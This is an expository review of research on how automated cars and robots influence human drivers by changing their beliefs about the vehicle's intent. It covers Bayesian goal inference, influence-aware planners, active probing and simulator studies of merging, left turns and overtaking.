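# How robots and automated cars change what people do by changing what they believe about the robot's intent

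## How can a car make a driver brake by changing what she expects?

Belief-mediated influence means changing what a person does by changing what she believes. Robots that move among people have this influence even if nobody designed them to, because people watch how a robot moves, predict what it will do next and adjust their own plans. Much of the research concerns automated cars. Dragan (2017) points out in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that a car may never merge onto a highway if it treats the people around it as moving obstacles and stays out of their way. Roboticists have therefore looked for planning methods that account for people's reactions.

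Suppose an automated car is in the right-hand lane of a highway, a little ahead of a driver in the lane to its left. The car edges toward the line between the lanes, the driver brakes, and the car moves into the gap. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the same manoeuvre as an example of how vehicles influence each other.

Something close to this happens on real roads. In the autumn of 2024 Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) took six cars with commercial driver assistance onto Interstate 24 near Nashville, as they describe in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*. Three of the cars made enough assisted lane changes in front of another car from the test fleet for the team to study the driver behind. All three sometimes made that driver slow down. The braking was mild apart from one case harder than 3 m/s², which is unusual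 on a highway. (The drivers behind were the project's own safety drivers, so the public might brake more or less readily.)

A log of speeds and distances shows that a driver braked, but not why. There are at least four possible causes: her path was physically blocked, her beliefs changed, her preferences changed, or she was startled and braked by reflex.

### Four routes to the same brake

The simplest way a car can make a driver brake is by physically blocking her. If the car is already in her lane, or far enough into it that she will hit it unless she slows down, she has to brake whatever she thinks it plans to do. The hard case on Interstate 24 looks like an example of this. When Mattas and colleagues simulated how an attentive driver would respond to that lane change, the simulated driver had to brake hard to avoid a crash. The team decided not to repeat the manoeuvre for safety reasons.

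In the merge above, though, the car is still in its own lane and could stay there, so the road in front of the driver is as open as before. She brakes because she now thinks the car is more likely to be about to enter her lane, which makes this a case of changed belief. This requires her to be paying attention. In the driver models that Dragan describes, attentive drivers brake when a car nudges closer to their lane, while distracted drivers keep going.

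A change in the driver's preferences could also make her brake. If a sign on the back of the car thanked people for letting it in, a driver who read it might mind the lost seconds less and brake, even though her forecast of the car's path hadn't changed. Sadigh represents a driver's preferences as a reward function, a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the lane boundaries, so a change in preferences is a change in the weights. People disagree about how deep the difference between changing a belief and changing a preference is, but the two are easy to distinguish in the arithmetic below.

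*Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) defines startle as a defensive reflex triggered by a sudden and intense stimulus, and surprise as the result of a mismatch between expectation and reality. Startle involves neither forecasts nor weights, and a slow drift can surprise a driver without startling her. According to *A broadband acoustic stimulus is more likely than a pure tone*, a startling sound can trigger a movement the person has already prepared so quickly that muscle activity begins in under 65 milliseconds. The sound has to be very loud to do this reliably. *What Is the StartReact Effect?*, a review of this research, reports startle responses in the neck muscles in fewer than 20% of trials with sounds of 100 to 104 decibels. In healthy young adults, the share exceeds 80% only from about 120 decibels.

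Drivers react far more slowly than that when a car comes into their lane. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) compare their driver model with a simulator study in which an oncoming car steered toward the participant's lane. Participants generally first braked or steered about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the incursion began. That is plenty of time for a belief to form, though it doesn't prove that one did. A single brake can also have several causes. For example, a violent swerve might first startle a driver and then give her good reason to expect the car to end up in front of her.

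### Belief, preference, intent and conditional policy

A belief, here, is the probability a driver gives to something about the car. For Dragan, that something can be the car's goal, or even how its reward function trades efficiency against safety. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), beliefs are only about where the other car will be. Their simulated driver holds a set of probability distributions over its position at particular moments in the near future. She compares these with her own planned path, works out the chance of a collision, and changes her plan when that chance passes her personal threshold. If the other car speeds up, she updates her forecast of its position but forms no view on whether its driver is impatient.

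Preference means how much a person values an outcome, such as saving time or keeping a safe gap, regardless of how likely she thinks it is.

Intent is what the robot is set to do. It can mean at least three things: the planned path (cross the line within the next three seconds), the policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) or the objective (reach the exit quickly without a collision). None of these implies that the car has a mind. They also don't always match, since a car's objective may favour the left lane while its planned path keeps it in the right one for now.

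In a merge, the most important part of the robot's intent is its conditional policy, the rule for what it will do in each case, including when the person does not give way. Two cars with the same goal of getting into the left lane can drift toward the line in exactly the same way, but if the driver behind holds her speed, one will enter anyway and the other will fall back and wait. She can't tell them apart from the drift, and if she brakes, she never finds out which kind of car it was.

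### Inferring a goal from movement

The standard account of how an observer gets from movement to goal is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the goal before the movement began. P(path so far | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable this movement would be if that were the goal. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives her new belief. She can repeat this with each new glimpse, using her latest belief as the prior. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes this step-by-step version for a robot that infers which task a person is walking toward. Dragan applies the same reasoning to people who watch a robot.

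The likelihood is the difficult part, since somebody has to say which movements go with which goals. The usual assumption is that efficient paths are more probable. Fisac, Liu and colleagues, in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, write it like this:

P(path | goal) = exp(−β × cost of path) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all paths to that goal

The experiments measured efficiency by distance travelled, so the most efficient path was the shortest. β sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. When β is very large, she expects the shortest path and almost nothing else. As β falls toward zero, she treats every path as equally likely, so she can infer nothing about the goal from the movement.

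A sideways drift is an efficient way to start a lane change but a detour for a car going straight, so it is evidence of a lane change. This inference works less well when the same movement is an efficient start toward several goals. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm reaching toward one of two neighbouring objects. An observer would expect a straight reach if she already knew the target, but if she doesn't know it, a straight reach leaves her unsure which object it is. An early curve to one side wastes some motion but lets her tell sooner. Roboticists call motion legible when an observer can infer the true goal from it early and with confidence. Dragan reports that participants identified an arm's goal faster when the arm exaggerated its movement toward one side.

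The efficiency assumption has limits, because people plan badly and change their minds. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) extends the inference to agents with imperfect plans by having the observer reason about the agent's plans as well as its goals. Drivers may also expect an automated car to move oddly, in which case their β is low for reasons unrelated to geometry.

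A driver's prior expectations can matter as much as the other car's movement. The simulated driver that Schumann and colleagues built starts out expecting vehicles to stay in their lanes, and gradually gives up that expectation as the other car breaks the rule. Its surprise accumulates, and once it reaches a threshold, the simulated driver makes a new plan. In one version of the incursion, where the oncoming car headed straight at the participant at a shallow angle, the simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of runs, and most of the human participants crashed too. According to Schumann and colleagues, the simulated driver crashed partly because it kept expecting the other car to return to its own lane.

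### The merge in numbers

Now give the driver in the merge some costs. The units are arbitrary.

| | The car stays out | The car enters |
|---|---|---|
| She brakes | 1 | 1 |
| She holds speed | 0 | 10 |

Let p be the driver's estimate of the probability that the car enters her lane if she holds speed. Holding speed then carries an average penalty of 10p, while braking always carries a penalty of 1, so she brakes when p is above 0.1. Before the drift, p is 0.05, so the average penalty for holding speed is 0.5 and she keeps going. The drift raises p to 0.3 and that average to 3, so she brakes. The underlying penalties of 10 and 1 have not changed, and her lane is still empty.

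Other ways to make her brake would appear differently in this table. If the car changed her preferences, p would stay at 0.05, so she would brake only if the cost of braking fell below 0.5 or the cost of a car cutting in rose above 20. If the car blocked her, p would be 1 because the car would already be there. If it startled her, she would brake without making the comparison.

The threshold of 0.1 reflects this driver's preferences. Someone who minds braking twice as much has a threshold of 0.2. Real drivers seem to vary a good deal. Siebinga and colleagues fitted separate risk thresholds to 18 people who had merged in fixed pairs in a simple simulator with pedals but no steering. In one pair, the left driver did most of the adjusting while the right driver barely changed speed.

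Seeing the car drift could raise p, the driver's probability that it will enter her lane if she holds her speed, from 0.05 to 0.3. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.1 that the car's goal is to get into her lane. She thinks half of the cars with that goal would enter even if she held her speed, and cars without it never would, so p is 0.05. Then the car drifts, and she judges such a drift to be 13.5 times as probable from a car with that goal as from a car without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the goal rises to 0.6 and p rises to 0.3. If she thinks drivers and machines constantly wander in their lanes, she might judge the drift only twice as probable. The probability of the goal then rises to about 0.18 and p to about 0.09, and she holds her speed. An influence-aware planner, which chooses a car's actions partly for the human response it predicts they will cause, therefore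 has to predict correctly how she will interpret the movement and how bad she considers each outcome.

It is easy to confuse p, which is conditional on the driver not braking, with the overall probability that the car will end up in front of her. Suppose every car that aims to enter takes the gap if she brakes. After the drift, the chance that the car ends up in front is 0.6 if she brakes and 0.3 if she doesn't. A passenger who knows that she always brakes would correctly forecast 0.6, but the driver's decision depends on p, which is 0.3.

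This mistake can change what she does. Suppose a weaker drift leads her to give the goal a probability of 0.15. Then p is 0.075, and by her own weighing of the outcomes she should hold speed. If she uses 0.15 instead, she brakes, partly because of an entry that would be possible only if she braked. This problem doesn't arise in the incursion experiments, because the oncoming car followed a fixed path whatever the participant did. A merging car can respond to her, so her beliefs have to include what it would do if she braked and what it would do if she held speed.

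*A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) examined 249 normal and 77 dangerous cut-ins and found that most drivers began to brake when the other car reached the lane line. Very few braked earlier than that, although drivers braked sooner in the dangerous cases than in the normal ones. Similarly, the attentive-driver model in UN Regulation 157, as described in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), brakes only if the other car is moving sideways toward the driver. For most people, then, a jump from 0.05 to 0.3 probably requires a car that is at the line and still moving over, and a car that has only left the middle of its lane may not be enough.

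## Where is the driver's belief in a planner that influences her?

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that can move a car toward a driver's lane to make her brake, and predict the braking fairly well, without any variable for what she believes. Several later planners do include beliefs, but often only the car's beliefs about the driver, not hers about the car.

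### Planning with her reply built in

The planner searches for the car's best sequence of steering and acceleration over a short horizon. For each sequence it considers, it works out how the driver would respond. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, writes this as two nested maximisations:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

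Here x is the current state of the cars, u_R is the car's planned actions, u_H is the driver's actions, and R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's total rewards over the horizon. The first line gives the driver's best reply to the car's plan. The second gives the plan with the highest total reward for the car, given her reply.

The researchers estimated her reward function from recordings of people driving in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that best explains the recorded driving.

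A toy version shows why this changes the car's behaviour. Let m be how far into the driver's lane the car plans to go, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and let b be how hard she brakes. Say her reward is 4mb − 2b², where the first term makes braking more worthwhile the further the car comes in, and the second penalises braking. Her best reply is then b = m. Say the car's reward is 2b − m², which rises as her braking opens a gap and falls as the car moves over. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle takes b as fixed, so the best m is 0 and the car stays in its lane. If the planner instead uses b = m, the car's reward becomes 2m − m², which is highest at m = 1, so the car merges.

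With many variables, the planner improves the plan a little at a time. It needs to know how her reply shifts when the plan shifts, and Sadigh gets this from the fact that no small change to her best reply can raise her reward:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

In the toy version, the first derivative on the right is −4 and the second is 4, which gives 1, so her braking rises one for one with m. Everything on the right comes from her reward function, and the formula contains no probabilities.

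### Three manoeuvres and ten drivers

Sadigh tested the planner in three scenarios. In each, she compared two cars. The first car's reward covered only avoiding collisions and driving fast, while the second's also included a term for something the driver did.

In the first scenario, the two cars are in separate lanes of a highway, and the extra term penalises the driver's speed. The planner moves its car in front of her because it predicts that she will brake. In the second, the car starts ahead of her in the same lane, and the extra term rewards her ending up further left or right. The car blocks two lanes, so she moves into the third. In the third scenario, at an intersection, the car backs up slightly and she crosses first.

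The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them in. The merge doesn't need the extra term, since, according to Sadigh and colleagues, the planner also merges in front of a driver when that gets the car to its own goal faster. In a poster, they contrast this with a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind her.

Ten people, all with at least two years of driving experience, then drove against the planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the planner was set to slow them down (F(1, 160) = 228.54), moved left or right when it was set to move them that way (F(2, 227) = 55.58), and crossed the intersection first more often when it was set to make them do so (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41). All three results had p < 0.0001. These statistics are strong evidence that the effects were real in this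 simulator, but they don't measure how large the effects were, and they come from many measurements of the same ten people. The drivers' speeds changed in the predicted direction but differed from those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly.

The study measured where people drove, how fast, and who crossed first, but not what they expected the car to do. In two of the scenarios they may not have needed to expect anything, because the car had already moved in front of them or was taking up two lanes, so it was physically in their way.

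### How the belief dropped out

Sadigh's thesis starts from a richer model, a game between two players with partial information. Both players can see the physical situation, but neither knows the other's reward function, so the driver can form beliefs about what the car is programmed to achieve. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also describes this game and the assumptions that reduce it to a problem a computer can solve.

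The thesis gives three reasons for not solving the game. Solving it takes too much computation even when the players have only a limited set of discrete actions, and a driver's actions are continuous. The game can also have several equilibria, with no obvious way to choose between them. Finally, Sadigh writes that people don't seem to solve games in everyday tasks "when they are not playing chess".

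The planner therefore uses a simplified version of the game. The driver's reward function is estimated in advance and held fixed. The planner plans only a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. It models the driver as extrapolating the rest of the car's plan from what the car has done so far and choosing her best reply, rather than reasoning about the game.

At this point the driver still has a crude belief about the car, because she extrapolates a single guess about its planned path, and that guess could be wrong. Sadigh then sets the guess equal to the car's actual plan, reasoning that people can extrapolate well over such a short horizon. The driver therefore responds to what the car will actually do over the next few moments, as if she could read its plan.

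The simplified model removes the driver's uncertainty about what the car will do, as the toy version shows. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the car will come fully into her lane and a 0.7 chance that it will stay out. Her expected reward from braking at level b is 4 × 0.3 × b − 2b², so she brakes at 0.3. In the simplified model, she brakes at 1 if the car is going to enter and at 0 if it isn't. She can also start braking at the same moment the car starts to move over, before she can see any drift. Real drivers need a few seconds to react, as they did when the oncoming car steered toward their lane.

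A driver modelled without a belief about the car's intent can't learn anything from its movements. In the earlier merge example, the driver braked because she took the drift as a sign that the car might enter. In the 2016 model, a car that planned to drift and then return to the middle of its own lane would affect her only if the drift brought it uncomfortably close. Similarly, at the intersection, most people would probably take a car that backs up to be giving way, but in the model backing up helps only because it leaves the driver more room. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge this in their abstract, which says the behaviours arise "without ever explicitly modeling communication".

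In *Autonomous Cars that Coordinate with People*, a talk about this research, Dragan says that people "interpret and respond to the car's actions". The equations include how people respond to those actions but not how they interpret them.

The fixed plan causes a second problem, because the car replans. The driver in the model takes the car's path as settled and chooses her best response to it, without considering what the car would do if she held her speed. In reality, the planner carries out one step, checks what she did, and may drop the rest of the path. She therefore needs to consider the car's conditional policy, meaning how it would respond to each action she might take, rather than a single path.

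Her beliefs may also end up in her reward function by accident. Suppose a driver in the training data slows down beside a car because she thinks it might cut in, but the car stays in its lane. If the model is built on the assumption that she knew it would stay, it can't explain her braking as caution about what might happen, so the fitted reward function overstates how much she cares about keeping her distance. The simulated cars in the thesis's training data followed precomputed routes, so it was correct to treat their paths as fixed, but a person in the simulator might not have known those routes.

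The model can still be useful for planning, because it can predict the driver's reaction correctly even when it is wrong about the reason for it. Sadigh claims only that the simplification is good enough for everyday tasks, and expects it to do badly in adversarial ones.

### Planners in which the car has beliefs about the driver

Some drivers won't brake when a car merges in front of them, and a planner that uses one reward function for everybody can't tell who they are. Sadigh's thesis deals with this by giving the car a belief about the driver. The planner assigns a probability to each of a few types of driver, such as attentive and distracted, and updates the probabilities after each action she takes:

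new P(type) ∝ P(her action | situation, car's action, type) × old P(type)

The planner also gets a bonus for actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the driver's type, measured as the drop in the entropy of its probabilities. Entropy is highest when all the types are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A nudge toward the driver's lane earns this bonus because an attentive driver will react and a distracted one will probably carry on as before. Researchers call this active probing.

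Eight people tested the method in the simulator, paying attention to the road in some runs and playing a phone game in others. The planner estimated an average probability of 0.66 that the driver was attentive when they were, and 0.34 when they were distracted. It identified their state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. On the highway, the car nudged toward the driver's lane and moved back when the driver was distracted. The method was not ready for a road, because in some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or even hit it.

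The car's retreat from distracted drivers is a conditional policy, since how far the car goes depends on how the driver reacts. But each type of driver in the model responds optimally to the car's actual planned path, as in 2016. The planner tracks what the nudge reveals about the driver but ignores what the nudge might lead her to think about the car.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) applies the same idea to a driver stuck behind an automated car. Both cars travel at 20 m/s, so an observer might conclude that she wants to drive at that speed. The belief is again the planner's belief about the driver. The planner assigns a probability to each of 30 speeds she might want and picks the actions that should change those probabilities the most. In a simulation where she wanted to drive at 25 m/s, it estimated 23.56 m/s after 50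 seconds, while a planner that only watched her estimated 19.86 m/s. The car then braked in front of her so that she would change lanes.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) extends probing beyond cars. Its robot steers people toward situations where different goals call for different next moves. For example, the first steps for pancakes and muffins are much the same, so the robot tries to make the step where they differ come sooner. The method inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives in a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek. The robot assigns probabilities to what the person wants to make or where she is going, but the method's model of the person includes no corresponding probabilities about the robot.

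Papers in this area can be confusing about whose belief they mean. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) has a section called "Actively Shaping Human Belief", but the beliefs in its equations are the automated car's probabilities for whether the other driver intends to yield, merge aggressively or cruise. The term for influence measures how far the car's own predicted motion is from a target. In simulated merges and intersections, the planner succeeded more often and finished faster than existing methods. Influencing a driver this way may well involve changing what she believes, but no variable in the model represents her belief.

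Researchers have known for years that the driver's belief matters. A National Science Foundation award helped fund the 2018 paper, and the award's abstract, reproduced by the grant database Grantome, mentions both how much people trust the robot and "what they think the robot will do."

### A planner that models what the driver thinks of the car

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) gives the driver a belief about the car. In its example, an automated car and a human driver approach an intersection without signals, at right angles to each other, and whoever reaches the crossing line first has the right of way.

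Each of them can be a leader, who intends to go first, or a follower, who intends to yield. (Sadigh also calls her planner a leader-follower game, but only in the sense that the car picks its plan first and the driver responds.) A follower considers the worst thing the other could do after each of her possible actions and chooses the action whose worst case is least bad. A leader assumes the other is a follower and chooses her best action on that basis. They have a conflict to resolve when both are leaders.

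The driver doesn't know the car's role, so she estimates the probability that it is a leader. At each step she compares the car's movement with what she would expect from a leader and from a follower, and updates her estimate by Bayes' rule. Suppose a leader would now be going 5 m/s and a follower 3.5 m/s, and the car is going 4.8 m/s. If she expects her predictions to have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of about 1 m/s, this speed is about 2.3 times as probable for a leader as for a follower. Her estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.70, and another such observation would raise it to 0.84.

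Her belief can then change her own role. In the intersection study, if she thinks the car is more likely than not to be a leader, the follower role suits her. If she currently plans to go first, she switches to following with probability p_a, which represents how easily she is influenced. If she thinks the car is equally likely to be a leader or a follower, she keeps her current role.

This switch does not depend on what she stands to lose. In the merge example, she braked once the probability of the car entering passed 0.1, because being cut off was ten times as bad as braking. Here the threshold is always one half, and a belief of 0.51 has the same effect as a belief of 0.99. Her reward matters only afterwards, when she chooses how to drive as a leader or a follower.

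The planner uses all of this in a method called branching model predictive control, which chooses the car's path from 11 candidate trajectories covering the next five seconds. The driver's role is uncertain too, so the planner starts with two branches, one in which she is a leader and one in which she is a follower. For a point partway through the five seconds, it calculates what she would have concluded from the car's movement up to then and how likely she would be to change role. Each branch then splits in two, giving four possible futures. The planner picks the trajectory with the best average reward across these futures, from those that keep the cars at least 7.5 metres apart with a probability of at least 98%, and then it replans.

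The car's early movement therefore affects its score in two ways: it gets the car closer to the line, and it changes the driver's belief, which changes how she drives in the second half of the plan. The 2016 planner had no equivalent of the second effect.

### What happened at the simulated intersection

He and colleagues first ran 1,000 simulations in which the car followed the simple leader-follower rules and did not plan around the driver's belief. The car never reached the line first when the simulated driver started as a leader, but it did so 97.9% of the time when she started as a follower.

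They then switched the car to the new planner and did 1,000 runs for each combination of the driver's starting role, her true p_a and the planner's estimate of p_a.

| Driver's starting role | Her true p_a | Planner's estimate of p_a | Car reached the line first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |
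| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

With accurate estimates, the new planner raised the car's share from 0% to 87.8% against a driver who initially intended to go first. No run had a collision or a breach of the safety distance.

The planner could overestimate how easily the driver would change her mind with surprisingly little effect, probably because she gets many chances to switch. If she keeps thinking that the car is a leader and has a 30% chance of switching at each step, the chance that she has switched after ten steps is about 97%.

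Underestimating her willingness to give way mattered far more. Against a driver who started as a leader, the car usually crossed first when the estimate was 0.98 but never did at 0.95. He and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, which allows only a 2% chance of getting too close. At 0.95, the planner calculates up to a 5% chance that she won't give way. The car then gave way even to many drivers who had started out intending to yield.

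Each time the planner replans, it resets the driver's belief and assumes she thinks the car equally likely to be a leader or a follower, whatever the car has done so far. Suppose the car has been slow and she now gives only a 0.16 probability to its being a leader. One burst of speed like the one above would raise that to about 0.30, so she would still expect the car to yield and would have no reason to change role. The planner, starting from 0.5, would predict that the probability would rise to 0.70 and that she would give way. The opposite error is also possible, where the car tries to convince a driver who is already convinced.

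Her options are also narrow. She assumes that the car has one fixed role, although the car under the new planner has no role at all and simply picks whichever trajectory scores best. (Whether a belief like hers counts as true is a separate question.)

The larger gap is that He and colleagues tested no people. They programmed the simulated driver's belief to change, using nearly the same rules that the planner used to predict her. The results show that a planner can exploit such a belief if real drivers have one and act on it as the simulated driver does. He and colleagues leave experiments with real drivers to future work.

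## Do drivers respond to beliefs about intent, or only to what they see the car do?

A driver waiting to turn left sees an oncoming car slow down, and she turns in front of it. She may have concluded that the car was giving way, or she may just have seen that she had more time. The second explanation is simpler because it requires no belief about intent, only the car's distance and its time to arrival (how long it would take to reach her at its present speed). Both explanations predict the same turn, so it is hard to tell them apart with an experiment that varies only how the car moves.

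### A brief slowdown at a left turn

In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) had 19 people turn left across the path of an oncoming automated car in a driving simulator. The car had the right of way. Its seats were empty, and the researchers told participants that it was fully autonomous. A truck initially blocked the driver's view of the car. When the truck pulled away, the car was 80 metres from the driver, a distance it would cover in either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds at its initial speed.

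The car kept its speed for a quarter of a second and then followed one of five scripts. Two were nudges, which are small movements made to affect another road user's decision. In the slowing nudge, the car braked at 4 m/s² for one second and then returned to its original speed over the next second. The speeding-up nudge was the reverse. In two longer manoeuvres, the car braked or accelerated for two seconds and then stayed at the new speed. In the fifth script, it never changed speed. Each driver faced every combination of script and starting time 20 times, which gave 3,800 decisions.

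The table compares each manoeuvre with constant speed. The last column converts the effect for a driver who would otherwise go half the time.

| What the car did | Effect on the log-odds of going | Chance of going, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed for two seconds | +1.50 | 82% |
| Slowed, then recovered | +0.50 | 62% |
| Sped up, then recovered | −0.13 (p = 0.35) | 47% |
| Sped up for two seconds | −0.78 | 31% |

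The slowing nudge clearly changed drivers' decisions, but it also gave them slightly more time. It left the car 4 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, a delay of 0.22 or 0.28 seconds depending on the initial speed. In the same regression, an extra second of initial time to arrival raised the log-odds of going by 1.82, so the nudge had about the same effect as an extra 0.27 seconds. The delay is therefore enough to explain roughly the whole effect, even if the nudge didn't make drivers believe the car was yielding.

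The match could be partly luck, though. Drivers who went had decided after about 0.6 seconds on average, while the car was still braking and before anyone could tell that it would speed up again. With the two-second slowdown, the numbers don't match. The car would have arrived at least 2.6 seconds late, but the slowdown affected decisions only as much as a delay of about 0.8 seconds would have, presumably because many drivers had decided before most of the delay built up.

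Only the slowing nudge had a clear effect, but the standard errors of both estimates are 0.14, too large to establish that drivers were less sensitive to speeding up than to slowing down. Drivers did go less often when the car accelerated for the full two seconds. If they were less sensitive to speeding up, their beliefs about the car's intent could also explain why. The car had the right of way, so drivers probably expected it to keep going, and a burst of speed gave them little new information, whereas a slowdown was a reason to reconsider.

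Drivers could also press a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed confusing, weird or unintuitive. They pressed it most often for the two-second slowdown, mainly on trials in which they waited. Drivers who found the slowdown odd must have expected the car to do something else, but the button presses don't show whether those expectations affected what the drivers did.

### A model of the turn with no belief in it

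Zgonnikov and colleagues explained the decisions with a drift-diffusion model, which belongs to a family called evidence-accumulation models. The model keeps a running total of the evidence for going or staying. The total drifts up or down as the driver watches the car, with random noise on top, and she decides when it reaches an upper limit (go) or a lower limit (stay). In this case the drift at each moment is:

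drift = α × (time to arrival + β × distance − critical gap)

A gap larger than the critical value pushes the total toward going, and a smaller one pushes it toward staying. The fitted values were α = 0.55, β = 0.005 and a critical gap of 6.8, with limits at +1.3 and −1.3. The total started two-thirds of the way toward the upper limit.

In the trials where the car starts 5.5 seconds away, a car that holds its speed is 62 metres from the driver after 1.25 seconds and 4.3 seconds from reaching her. The formula then gives a drift of about −1.2 per second, which moves her quickly toward a decision to stay. If the car has instead been braking for the last second, it is 64 metres away and, at its lower speed, 6.1 seconds from reaching her. The drift is then only about −0.2 per second, so noise can much more easily carry the total up to the limit for going. The slowdown therefore makes her more likely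 to turn, even though the formula has no term for whether the car is giving way.

The researchers fitted the model to the trials with constant speed and the two long manoeuvres, then used it to predict the nudge trials. The model closely matched 19 of the 20 distributions of response times and correctly predicted the direction of the nudge effects. They also tried adding a term for the car's acceleration, which might have captured drivers reacting to braking itself as a signal, but this didn't improve the fit.

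This result supports the simpler explanation, although it doesn't rule out beliefs. The model overestimated by about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds how long drivers took to decide to stay after a slowing nudge, because they often committed early, when the model's evidence for staying was still weak. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that a long, obvious slowdown might work as a conscious yielding signal even if a brief one doesn't. Studies of pedestrians had found that acceleration matters in its own right, but the pedestrians were closer to the cars than these drivers were, and the simulator's limited visual detail may have made braking hard to see.

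The model's constants could also reflect a belief. Zgonnikov and colleagues say participants had a head start toward going because they were told to turn left on every trial. But a driver who generally expects automated cars to brake for people would also have one. If her expectation is the same on every trial, fitting the model can't distinguish it from a habit or an instruction.

### The same motion from a human and a machine

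A better test keeps the car's motion the same and changes what drivers believe about it. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) did this with 30 people who had to decide whether to overtake a slow car while another car was coming toward them. In one session, participants believed the oncoming car was automated. In the other, they believed the experimenter was driving it, because he sat at a second simulator with a disconnected steering wheel. The same program controlled the car in both sessions.

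Across 3,438 decisions, who or what was supposedly driving the car made almost no difference to whether people overtook. The estimated effect on the log-odds of overtaking was 0.009, with a standard error of 0.16. A moderate effect is still possible, because the 95% range runs from odds about a quarter lower to almost 40% higher. A few people overtook more often in front of one type of car than the other.

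This result is weaker evidence against an effect of beliefs than it looks, because the experiment changed what drivers were told about who was driving the other car, not about what that car would do. If a driver expects both people and machines to hold their speed when someone pulls out to overtake, telling her which one is driving gives her no reason to act differently.

Drivers may respond to what they have been told about how automated cars behave. Mohammad and colleagues report that in experiments by Soni and colleagues (2022) and Trende and colleagues (2019), drivers who had received such information accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. Three studies that gave no such information found no difference. We would expect this pattern if beliefs about the car affect what drivers do, but it comes from comparing separate studies that differed in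 other ways. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected of them. Or they may have felt less rude cutting in front of a machine, which would be a change in preference. Their choices alone can't show whether their beliefs or their preferences changed.

Mohammad and colleagues also had the oncoming car slow for two seconds, at either 2.5 or 5 m/s², and then recover. Neither slowdown had a detectable effect on whether people overtook (p = 0.56 and p = 0.51). Most likely, drivers couldn't see the slowdown well enough or in time. The car started 240 or 280 metres away, three times as far as in the left-turn experiment, and Mohammad and colleagues suggest that eyesight or the simulator's resolution was the limit. If drivers could see the slowdown, the result counts against both explanations, because the stronger one eventually put the car 20 metres further back, and an extra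 20 metres of initial distance multiplied the odds of overtaking by about 2.6.

They fitted a drift-diffusion model here too, again without including drivers' beliefs about intent. In the fitted model, the 40-metre difference between the two starting distances has about five times as much weight as the four-second difference between the two arrival times. A simulated driver with those weights hardly reacts to a change in speed, so the model reproduces the lack of a nudge effect.

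### Labelled cars on British and German slip roads

Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, also varied what drivers believed about who was in control. 27 people in Britain and 32 in Germany met another car at simulated motorway slip roads, where either the participant or the other car was joining the motorway. The other car first matched the participant's speed and then accelerated to 130 km/h, held its speed or slowed to 50 km/h. In half of the encounters, the other car had a turquoise light band, which participants knew meant it was driving itself.

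The clearest result was that drivers in both countries rated a car joining the motorway as most cooperative and least dangerous when it slowed down and pulled in behind them. In the British sample, the car's behaviour explained about 62% of the variance in cooperation ratings left after accounting for the other factors (partial η² = 0.623). These ratings show that people attach social meaning to a change of speed. But drivers gave them after the encounter, when they already knew how it had ended, so the ratings aren't a record of what they expected while deciding.

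The merging order is no better as a measure of belief. German participants always ended up behind a car that accelerated and in front of one that slowed, as they mostly would have by holding their speed. But when the joining car slowed, about a third of the British drivers braked so hard that it still merged ahead of them. They may have misread the slowdown or already decided to let the car in, but the data don't show which.

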